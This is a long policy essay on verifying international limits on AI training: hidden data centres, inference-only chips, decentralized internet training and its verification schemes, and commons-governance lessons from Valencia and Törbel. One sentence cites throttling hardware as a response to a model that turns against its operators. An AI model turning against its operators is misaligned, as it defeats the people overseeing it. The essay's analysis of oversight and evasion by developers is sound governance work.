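The Oxford researchers also suggest a way to include armed forces, though they call it highly speculative. Inspectors could check a small data centre inside a shipping container, which the military would then move to a secret location while the equipment continued to prove compliance. If this worked, a government would lose one of its best excuses for exempting its military from a limit.

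### Data centres that inspectors don't know about

Taps and sealed rooms work only where inspectors have installed them. Cankaya's design accounts for collusion between a government and its companies at monitored sites, but not for data centres that they build together in secret. He accepts that this problem is very important but leaves it out of his technical scheme because he thinks the solutions are mainly political.

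Satellite images and electricity records can help find very large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that a verifier could not completely rule it out. The smallest site a verifier could find would depend on what intelligence agencies can do by combining their methods, and there is little public evidence of that. Harack and colleagues see intelligence mainly as a check on whether a state has declared everything, and don't expect it to reveal in detail what a rival's computers are doing.

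Supply-chain records are more useful when the verifier compares several of them. A chip factory's sales should match its customers' purchases, and those should match what inspectors find in data centres. If there were a large discrepancy, the verifier would know which company to question, even without knowing where the missing chips were.

People may know about training that is missing from the records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre needs hardware suppliers and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers, and that interviews with them could expose undeclared sites. It also argues that whistleblowers would be especially valuable to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about hidden stockpiles. It predicts that whistleblowers would come forward because states would adopt such an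 agreement only if many people were already worried about AI.

This may be too optimistic about countries where talking to a foreign inspector counts as treason. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If fear reduced each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the chance that anyone would report would fall to about 18 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a single well-publicised arrest could frighten all of them.

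Detection does not have to be certain in order to deter cheating. Cankaya adopts a rule from cryptography, under which a secret cheater is deterred if:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of being caught, L is the loss from being caught and G is the gain from cheating. To deter cheating, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain if p is 87 per cent, but about five and a half times as large if p is 18 per cent. A state that expected a hidden project to give it a decisive lead might not be deterred by any penalty its rivals could impose.

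Decentralists will find some of these methods much harder to accept than a tap on a cable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which covers rules on research as well as on chips, notes that AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. Its suggestions therefore include anonymous channels for whistleblowers, but also financial surveillance, signals intelligence and sting operations against researchers who might join a secret project. Verifiers have to watch people more closely when they can learn less by counting chips, which is a good reason for decentralists to prefer a high limit that covers only very large training runs.

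### Checks by states on other states

Cankaya's design is much better for decentralists than the Chip Security Act. Rival parties would check compliance, each with its own computers, and none could certify it alone. The equipment also cannot switch off a data centre. A captured verifier could make false accusations or refuse to agree to a verdict, but it would need some other power to stop anyone's work.

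The parties are governments and the large companies that own data centres. The design protects a company's model from a foreign government, and it keeps customers' conversations inside the building. But the owner has to store those conversations, or enough information to reproduce them, in case the verifier picks them for a check. A service that normally deleted its customers' conversations would have to keep them, and its own government could then demand them. Customers could therefore have less privacy than before, even if no foreign inspector learned anything.

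The system could enforce many rules besides a limit on training. Cankaya argues that total FLOP counts are not enough to catch secret development, so he wants evidence that identifies each job. His example rules include a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Verifiers could search old records again with new software. This makes cheating riskier, but two governments could also agree to search for political speech they both disliked. A decentralist should want a narrower system that distinguishes training from inference and measures only training, even if it missed some violations.

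Rivalry protects the United States and China from each other, but it doesn't protect anybody else from an agreement between them. If both governments wanted to exempt a military project, they could have their computers approve it without anyone outside knowing. A citizen of a third country would have to trust the two governments not to collude, even without having to trust either one alone.

Public logs would help with part of this problem. In both designs, only the parties to the agreement receive the fingerprints. If the parties published them, neither could secretly alter old records, and outsiders could count how many checks had taken place. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites already record their certificates in public logs, and in 2015 Google used these logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's site without permission. Google could recognise a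 false certificate because it was for its own site, but an outsider could not tell from a training job's fingerprint whether the job was legal.

A useful log would need to contain facts that outsiders can understand. It could give the number of chips each country had declared, the number of failed checks and the explanation for each failure. It could also include the rules and the checking software. Anyone could then see whether governments had added a search for political speech, provided that the sealed room ran only the published software. Some details might have to wait a few months for security reasons.

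Inspectors from outside government could check what a log can't show. In a footnote about domestic regulation, Harack and colleagues mention that a regulator could build a verification centre that industry and civil society groups would also verify. An international agreement could extend this idea by giving the third cluster in Cankaya's sealed room to a group of universities or digital rights organisations. All three clusters must agree before releasing a verdict, so two governments could not certify a forbidden project without the group's consent.

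Independent scientists have done similar work before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The scientists could work there only because the Soviet government let them in. Inspectors of AI data centres would need a right of entry that neither government could withdraw alone, and funding from outside the companies they inspected. They would also need computers from a supplier they had reason to trust, which may be the hardest condition to meet while so few countries make advanced chips.

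## Chips that run models but cannot train them

Inspectors would have much less to check if most AI chips could not train models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause based on this principle. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can confirm that the other is pausing too.

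### What training needs and inference does not

When a model answers a question, data passes through its layers in one direction and the weights stay the same. Training adds a backward pass through the layers, called backpropagation, which computes how much each weight contributed to the error.

Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. The backward pass is the obvious candidate, but it is hard to remove because it uses the same arithmetic as inference. A layer with input X and weights W, both large tables of numbers, produces the output:

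Y = X × W

If D records how the error depends on each number in Y, training also has to calculate Xᵀ × D, which shows how to change the layer's weights, and D × Wᵀ, which passes the error back to the previous layer. The ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. A chip that can multiply any two tables can do all of this, so a designer who wants to prevent training would have to restrict something else.

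Limiting a chip's memory might allow it to run models but not train them. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training it with a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes, because the method also stores corrections to the parameters and running averages of earlier corrections. Limiting memory would make training harder, but an owner could spread the work over more chips.

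Slow connections would be a bigger obstacle. During training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text and share their corrections after every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inference doesn't need this sharing, because batches are independent of each other. For the same model, each exchange of corrections would involve about 200 gigabytes. At one gigabyte per second, that would take 200 seconds, so a million training steps would mean more than six years of waiting. The paper also warns that advances in distributed training may remove this obstacle.

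The most secure option is to build the weights permanently into the circuits, since nobody can train a model whose weights can't change. The company Taalas has done this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites Taalas's own figure of up to 17,000 tokens per second and AMD's purchase of the company in August 2026. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen give such chips as an example of what factories could make during the pause. A pause would make these chips a better investment, because developers now replace their best models so often that a chip built for one model soon goes out of date.

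Manufacturers could save money by making ordinary chips and blocking training with software, but owners would try to remove the block. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that roughly halved their speed when they detected Ethereum mining. By May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed.

Companies already make chips specifically for inference, but mostly to save money. Google originally designed its TPU for inference, and later versions could also train, according to *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019). Reading the prompt is the part of inference that is hardest to separate from training. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that companies increasingly use different chips for reading a prompt and for writing the answer. Writing speed depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory, but reading a long prompt takes a lot of parallel computation, as training does. Nvidia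 and AMD still use general-purpose chips for prompts. An inference-only chip would have to read prompts quickly without also being good at training.

### Chips already in data centres

Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Those chips would still exist after the pause began, so owners would have to register them, and inspectors would check that they were doing only inference until enough inference-only chips were available to replace them. Fithian expects tax records to help with the count, because a business that hid its chips would lose large deductions. That should work for companies but not for armies, which don't pay tax.

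The checks that would show whether chips are being used for training are not ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes three methods, at least one of which would have to work for governments to slow training substantially. Owners could prove what more than 95 per cent of their computation was for, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a secret training run lost its progress. Inspectors could instead repeat the calculations closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden data in the outputs. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian accepts that the tools need more time, but he thinks the size of a frontier training run makes cheating hard to hide.

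His point is strong at the start of a pause. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the work at a site with 100,000 such chips, the owner could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000. Training a model like Astra on those would take about seven to ten years. But if better algorithms halved the necessary compute every year, a run that started four years into the pause would take only five to eight months. The old chips therefore have to be taken out of use well before the ten years are up. According to Mint, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

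A hardwired pause replaces the chips, so it would also stop training capacity from growing and then reduce it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a simpler pause, in which countries double their compute every six months. A country that cheats can advance faster as its stock of chips grows, so its rival has less time to respond. In the paper's main example, the two countries have good reason to keep the agreement for only 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they are far short of ten years.

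By contrast, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use all their compute for inference. That would be much quicker, but every chip could go back to training at any time, and the project sees the rule as a stopgap.

### Cost and enforcement

Holliday says inference-only chips could run existing models very efficiently, so countries would keep most of the economic benefit they already get from AI. In the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly said of pauses in general that there would be no "material slowdown" in growth. But the world would go without whatever ten years of better models would have brought.

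Enforcement relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the chips' circuits. Each machine ships in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the machines' mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. It concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could halt production as a last resort.

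A superpower that refused to join could still build its own industry openly. Fithian thinks other countries could slow it down a lot, but he admits that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. Holliday says finding the political will to agree may be the hardest part of the plan.

### A limit fixed at manufacture

Buterin's plan for a worldwide pause relies on an authority whose weekly signature lets chips keep running. Under the hardwired pause, what each chip can do is fixed once it leaves the factory. Its owner could keep using an existing model for as long as the hardware worked, even without an internet connection, so a missed signature couldn't stop a hospital's computers. Anyone who later captured the regulator could change the next generation of chips but couldn't switch off the ones already sold.

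A fixed limit on what a chip can do can also protect privacy better than monitoring how it is used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers running automated filters over every prompt, answer and use of tools to detect forbidden research. If a chip cannot train models, nobody has to read conversations to check that it isn't training one.

However, a fixed limit can't respond to new dangers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for chips that normally run at full speed but slow down when necessary, for example if a model turns against its operators. An inference-only chip would run such a model as fast as any other.

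Some authority would also have to remain in place for the whole ten years to inspect the factories, decide whether each new design counted as inference-only, and eventually decide whether to end the pause. It would also have to monitor the old chips while they were still in use. The paper also suggests "scientific preserves", internationally governed centres where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Somebody would choose which researchers to admit, which is the kind of discretion Buterin's rules for credible neutrality are meant to avoid.

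Chip factories would be the most valuable thing to capture, since a government could secretly use one to make training-capable chips for its army. Inspectors can watch a few factories much more easily than thousands of data centres, but if they failed at one factory, a single country could gain a monopoly on training.

### Fine-tuning and the leaders' advantage

The pause would hurt many people who don't want to build a more powerful model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, for example to improve its output in a minority language. It is much cheaper than building a model from scratch, so small groups can afford it, but it usually needs the same backward pass. Once the old chips were gone, these groups could still put instructions and documents into a prompt, but they couldn't change the model itself on an inference-only chip.

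The hardwired pause could spare home computers, but as with Buterin's plan, governments would be tempted to include them later. The op-ed in Mint focuses on fleets of hundreds of thousands of chips and concedes that detecting someone training a small model on a single machine may be impossible. To the Astral Codex Ten commenter who dreaded controls on home computers, laptop chips that couldn't train AI would be "DRM on my hardware", or a manufacturer's lock.

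Like other caps on training, the pause would protect today's leading companies from new rivals. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that the leaders could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now big enough both to encourage regulation and to control what it looked like. He was talking about their calls for a slowdown, but they would have more to gain from this proposal.

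Open-weight models would provide some competition, because anyone with a suitable chip could run them. But they would stay as far behind the leading models as they were when the pause began. A government could make the leading companies license their models at a regulated price, but then officials would be setting prices for an entire industry.

### Chips that run only approved models

In the interview, Holliday describes an optional stricter version in which the chips would run only models that had passed safety standards. The op-ed makes approval part of the plan from the start. For a decentralist, the stricter version is very different from the basic one because it requires somebody to decide which models people may use. The basic chip would run any existing model that fitted on it, including an open-weight model that every government disliked.

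A manufacturer could enforce approval by building chips that calculate a fingerprint of a model's weights and refuse to run the model unless an authority has signed that fingerprint. If the authority could withdraw its signature, it would have the continuing control that the basic design avoids. In June 2026 the US government had to order Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. With chips like these, officials could have withdrawn approval themselves, which could also have stopped people from running a downloaded model on their own hardware.

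Building an approved model into a chip's circuits would be safer in this respect, because officials would approve the model once, before production, and couldn't revoke that approval later. But nobody could fix a dangerous flaw in the model without replacing the chip, and the company whose model officials chose would have customers for years.

The case for requiring models to be approved depends on how dangerous existing models are. *The Closing Window* (2026), which proposes a different pause, would leave inference on today's systems alone on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Under its proposal, if someone created a catastrophically dangerous system, authorities would have to either look for forbidden uses or check that chips ran only approved models. A list of approved models would let people keep their conversations private, whereas a search for forbidden uses might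 not. Even so, a decentralist should want authorities to have this power only once there is good evidence that such a dangerous model exists.

### Training on inference hardware

The basic design has a technical weakness that approval would largely fix. In reinforcement learning, producing the answers that earn rewards is inference. If this step took 90 per cent of the computation, a developer could run it on inference-only chips and would need only a tenth as many training-capable chips. The developer would have to keep loading the adjusted weights onto the inference-only chips, which the basic design would allow but a chip that ran only approved or built-in weights would not.

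Some methods of training need no backward pass at all. The software changes all the weights slightly in a random direction z, runs the model, and then runs it again with the opposite change:

g = [E(w + s × z) − E(w − s × z)] / 2s

Here w is the weights, s is the size of the change, E is the model's error, and g shows whether moving in that direction makes the error larger or smaller. Researchers have fine-tuned large language models this way, but training a frontier model from scratch with it would be extremely slow, because two runs of the model produce only one number for adjusting billions of weights.

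New methods may do better. *Learning While Inferring* (2026) presents a way for parts of a network to learn in parallel from local signals. The paper reports no tests on Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and suggests that the method may need specialised chips to reach full speed. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone could evade the pause soon, but a design meant to last ten years has to allow for methods nobody has invented yet.

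Holliday claims only that inference-only chips would not train new models efficiently. If a developer needed 100 times as many of them as ordinary chips, matching Astra in four to six months would take 10 million, about half the number of AI chips ever made. But if the compute required halved every year, about 310,000 would be enough after five years, and a large cloud company might legally own that many.

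Existing models could also improve without new training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes progress shifting towards models that reason for longer when they answer, and the pause would supply more of the chips they need. Holliday says models on inference-only chips could not improve themselves by training their successors. But millions of copies could still look for more efficient training methods, which would help anybody with hidden chips and shorten the time the pause could last. *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research that threatens to undermine its pause. Decentralists who accepted the basic chip because it needed little supervision might then find governments supervising research instead.

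## Models trained across the open internet

Most proposed limits depend on finding large data centres, but several decentralist projects train models on computers in many places. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research are start-ups that build software for this. Gensyn runs a market for computing power, and Templar is a project on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own currency for AI work. The best-documented large run among these projects used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of what a 10²⁵ FLOP limit would allow. But if the networks keep growing, a regulator may have to deal with many small participants instead of a few companies.

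### Training with little communication

Home internet connections are much too slow for chips to share their corrections after every training step, as they do in a data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training DeepSeek's V3 with sharing after every step would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

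In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs far less communication between sites. Each site trains a complete copy of the model alone for many steps on its own share of the text, then sends the other sites the total change in its weights. All the sites apply the average change, so they begin the next round with identical copies. The researchers found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

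Templar's largest model, Covenant-72B, used rounds of 30 steps and also compressed the updates. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B*, the software divides most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to two bits and adds 12 bits to record its position, so a block takes:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Sending the whole block at the usual 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The site keeps the changes it didn't send and adds most of their value to its next update. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips spent about 94.5 per cent of the time training.

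Spreading the work still wastes some of it, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model. A limit in FLOP would include the wasted computation, so a network that used its full allowance would produce a worse model than a company that used the same allowance in one data centre.

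### The largest runs

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives these totals:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Total FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved sites only | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9% |
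| Covenant-72B (Templar, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single chips | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but used the least computation, because Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money. 0G Labs (2026) claimed that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 and so held the record, but parameter count alone is weak evidence of how much computation a training run used.

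Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as the work of about 20 participants, because the software used at most 20 updates in any round. The average round used 16.9, but participants came and went, and at least 70 took part over the run. Each was expected to have eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are about as fast as 18 H100s, so the average round ran on the equivalent of roughly 300 H100s. At that pace, the network would have needed nearly five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

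Leading companies are far ahead. Fithian's estimate of the chips and time needed to train GPT-6 Astra implies at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if each chip worked as fast as an H100. That is nearly a thousand times Covenant-72B's total, and newer chips would make the gap larger. Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's model, but did slightly worse on several other tests.

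Anyone could in principle join the training of Covenant-72B, but Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that the cost of renting the eight B200 chips required, about $50 an hour, shut almost everyone out. His company, Macrocosmos, has a competing design that splits the model between participants, so that each needs only one chip, at about $1.25 an hour. But its Orion-100B run did not yet let strangers take part, and all the chips were in five American data centres. Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network by splitting it in a similar way, and its *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that decentralized training faces no core technical obstacle.

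### How fast the networks are growing

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. It calculated that decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but thought this unlikely within the decade because the networks would struggle to find enough chips.

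To estimate how much computation such networks could supply, Epoch AI looked at earlier projects that pooled people's computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's computers, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The Bitcoin comparison is much more optimistic because miners earn enough to pay for industrial buildings full of machines.

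Recent growth has been slower than the long-run average. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 16 months earlier, so the computation used in the largest run grew only about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029. At Epoch AI's rate of 20-fold a year, it would pass 10²⁵ in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ in late 2027.

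The companies' plans differ. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that Templar's successor, Teutonic, planned a model 14 times as large as Covenant-72B. Training it on the same amount of text would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the European threshold. Prime Intellect used a centralized system to train INTELLECT-3, the successor to its first two models.

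### How the networks check strangers' work

A network that pays strangers needs a way to check that they did the work. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which assigns each participant part of the training text. A validator, a computer that scores participants' updates to the model, measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying an update. If the update helps more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, it gets a negative score, because the participant may have copied someone else's work. The validator tests only some participants this way each round, but it runs quicker checks on all of them.

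Gauntlet checks whether an update is useful, but it can't confirm that the participant followed every instruction. Prime Intellect used a more exact check, TOPLOC, when it trained the model INTELLECT-2 by reinforcement learning in 2025. More than 800 computers contributed to the run, mostly by generating answers for the model to learn from. A dishonest participant could have saved money by generating answers with a smaller model and claiming they came from the right one.

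With TOPLOC, participants send a short fingerprint of the calculations behind each answer. A checker runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares its calculations with the fingerprint. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking can be up to 100 times as fast as writing the answer, because the checker can process all the words at once. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. The method also tolerates differences in how chips round numbers, so participants can use different hardware.

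Random samples are enough here too. If the checker tested one answer in twenty, someone who faked 100 answers would escape detection only about 0.6 per cent of the time. At TOPLOC's top speed, these tests would add about 0.05 per cent to the computing needed to generate the answers.

Gensyn's Verde protocol lets a customer check training by giving the same job to several trainers and accepting the result if they agree. If two disagree, a referee compares their records from halfway through the run to see whether they had already diverged. By repeatedly halving the range this way, the referee can find the first disputed step among a million with about 20 comparisons. It then finds the first disputed operation within that step and repeats only that operation to see who was right.

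Verde's referee does little computation, but the customer has to pay for the training at least twice. Verde gives the right answer if at least one trainer is honest. If a job used three trainers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, all three would be dishonest in about one job in 1,000. *Verde* (2025) warns that trainers might collude or suffer the same fault if they rent from the same data centre. Cankaya's design for rival governments relies on a similar principle, with each side repeating the work on its own computer.

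Decentralists evidently accept verification when they choose to take part and can read the rules. Someone who fails a TOPLOC check loses a payment but keeps control of their computer. This suggests that decentralists object less to verification than to who controls it and what the controller can do after a failed check. The comparison with compute limits is limited, though, because participants want to prove that they did the work, whereas a developer who has broken a compute limit wants to hide it.

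Even a decentralized network can have disputes about who controls it. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, reports that Templar's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor in April 2026, accusing one of Bittensor's co-founders of controlling the network centrally and calling its decentralization "theatre".

### Whether a limit could reach them

An open network has to announce a training run to recruit strangers, so it is easy to find. Templar's *Checkpoint One* describes public, time-stamped records of what participants contributed. Anyone could estimate Covenant-72B's total compute from its published figures, which is impossible for many leading companies' models.

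Stopping an open network would be harder, although an authority could start with the companies involved. SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reported that Prime Intellect had raised $130 million and had more than 6,000 customers, so it could hardly ignore a court order. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so Cloudflare could have blocked those exchanges. But according to BlockEden.xyz, other people restarted Templar from its open-source code after Dare's team left. A network might therefore survive an order that closed the company behind it.

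Decentralists would probably lose little from a high limit. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would still let the networks train a model with 200 times Covenant-72B's compute. If it applied to everyone, it would even help them catch up, because the leading companies could not exceed it either.

This argument fails if the limit is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and would monitor training above 10²² FLOP. It would also require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training had the equivalent of 18 H100s and would have had to register.

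The other conclusion is that growth will eventually force governments to choose between a limit they can't enforce and one that reaches small participants. Epoch AI similarly argues that decentralized training restricts which models regulators can control if they rely on finding large data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get the biggest laboratories to talk to the government, but asks whether decentralized training will make them permanently unworkable.

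Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would bring this choice closer. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and halves every year, while the largest network run starts at Covenant-72B's training compute and grows fivefold every year. The largest run would reach the threshold after about 16 months, compared with 23 months if the threshold stayed fixed.

Secret training is a separate problem, but measures against it could affect the same people. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models a wealthy developer that hides a training run, and concludes that it could exceed existing thresholds using sites too small to require registration. He expects bandwidth caps and monitoring of internet traffic to be ineffective, which removes one reason to monitor everyone's connection. He recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and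 requiring registration based on memory as well as speed. That registration requirement could also apply to a volunteer with a small group of chips and nothing to hide.

Governments could avoid some of this by regulating only large owners. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. A network would probably need big data centres to assemble that many, and a law could forbid those data centres from contributing to runs above the limit. Small owners would be unrestricted, so the limit would fail to cover only the runs they could manage among themselves.

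Folding@home gives a rough idea of how large those runs could be. At its peak in 2020, when the pandemic attracted many volunteers, it had enough computing power to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. Home computers have become faster since, so a similar turnout today might come close to 10²⁶ FLOP. Few AI projects are likely to attract so many people, especially for an illegal run. For several years, a government could probably enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP without monitoring volunteers, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require it to keep track of people who own only a handful of advanced chips.

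## Irrigation, pasture and rule-making by many centres

Some communities have limited their own use of shared resources for centuries without a government taking control or anybody dividing the land into private plots. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later shared a Nobel prize for her work, described how they set their own limits, watched one another and punished cheats. Many economists had predicted that farmers would ruin a shared pasture without government control or private plots, because each farmer gains by adding another cow. Hardliners likewise assume that a limit needs a powerful enforcer.

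### The canals of Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve rules for sharing the water, maintaining the canals and fining offenders. Some of the rules were already old. Ostrom estimates that farmers there have met to revise their rules for at least 550 years, and probably for close to 1,000.

Farms along each canal received water in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn came, he could take as much as his crops needed, provided he wasted none. If he wasn't ready, he had to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that most needed water came first.

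The farmers on each canal elected a chief officer, called a syndic, who had to farm land on that canal himself. He employed guards, but the farmers did much of the watching, because the next farmer in line was usually waiting nearby and would notice if his neighbour took too long. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sat as a court outside the cathedral and heard complaints in public, without lawyers. No syndic judged a case from his own canal. The seven also decided together when to switch to the rules for low water, so they shared an emergency power whose rules everyone knew beforehand, as the three bodies in Buterin's pause would.

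The best records of fines come from Castellón, a nearby community with similar rules. It imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most of them for a few pennies or less. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The accuser kept a third of the fine, much as whistleblowers would get a share under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act.

About 1,000 farmers each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, and the books record about 200 thefts a year. The rate of recorded theft was therefore:

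200 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.008

Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers obeyed the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

### The pastures of Törbel

In 1483, residents of the Swiss mountain village of Törbel signed articles setting up an association to regulate the summer pasture, forests and wasteland. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider the right to use any of these, because existing members decided whom to admit.

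A rule of 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, so each family's supply of hay set its limit. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, found the rule still in force in the 1970s. All citizens voted on the village statutes, and the local official who fined people for sending too many cows kept half of each fine.

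The rule was easy to check. Villagers counted the cows as soon as they reached the mountain, because the count determined how much cheese each family would get at the end of the summer. A family that hid a cow would have lost cheese. Fithian hopes tax deductions will give businesses a similar incentive to declare their AI chips.

The land stayed productive for centuries, and Törbel was not unusual. Haller writes in the introduction to a volume of research on Swiss commons that local organisations have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries.

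### A fishery that lost its limit

Ostrom also studied failures. In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers used nets half a mile long on a beach with room for only two at a time. They had worked out an elaborate rota that gave every net a turn at the best place and hour. They rarely quarrelled over the rota, but it did not limit the number of nets.

A 1933 law restricted each beach to the nets already in use, and Mawelle registered 32. When a new road and an ice factory raised the price of fish, villagers built more nets and officials let them. By 1945 there were 71. After several petitions, an official agreed in 1946 to cap the number at 77, though a few people later got permission for more. In the 1960s two local faction leaders used their connections with politicians to register another 24. The other fishers tried to skip the new nets in the rota, which led to a brawl at sea, and police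 stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. In 1971 the average net went into the water only seven times.

Hardliners could cite Mawelle as a case of capture, since politicians traded permits for votes. But capture there destroyed a limit that most fishers wanted. An AI company with friends in government might likewise prefer to weaken a limit for everybody rather than use it against its rivals.

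### Eight principles applied to AI

By comparing such cases, Ostrom arrived at eight principles that the lasting communities shared. She called them "quite speculative", and she had picked the successful cases because they had lasted. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the principles to AI governance, as ways to reduce destructive competition within a group while leaving room for experiment. A limit on AI training could use them as follows:

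| Ostrom's principle | Possible use in a limit on AI training |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A public definition of the chips and training runs that count |
| Rules that suit local conditions | National rules within a shared ceiling |
| A say in changing the rules for those they affect | Votes for developers and for the public |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Inspectors whom developers and citizens' groups can dismiss |
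| Penalties that rise by steps | A repeat check, then a fine, then a ban on buying chips |
| Quick and cheap settlement of disputes | A panel that rules on a failed check within days |
| Governments that respect users' right to organise | Legal recognition for checks that developers run themselves |
| Several layers of organisation, for large systems | Separate duties for data centres, countries and an international body |

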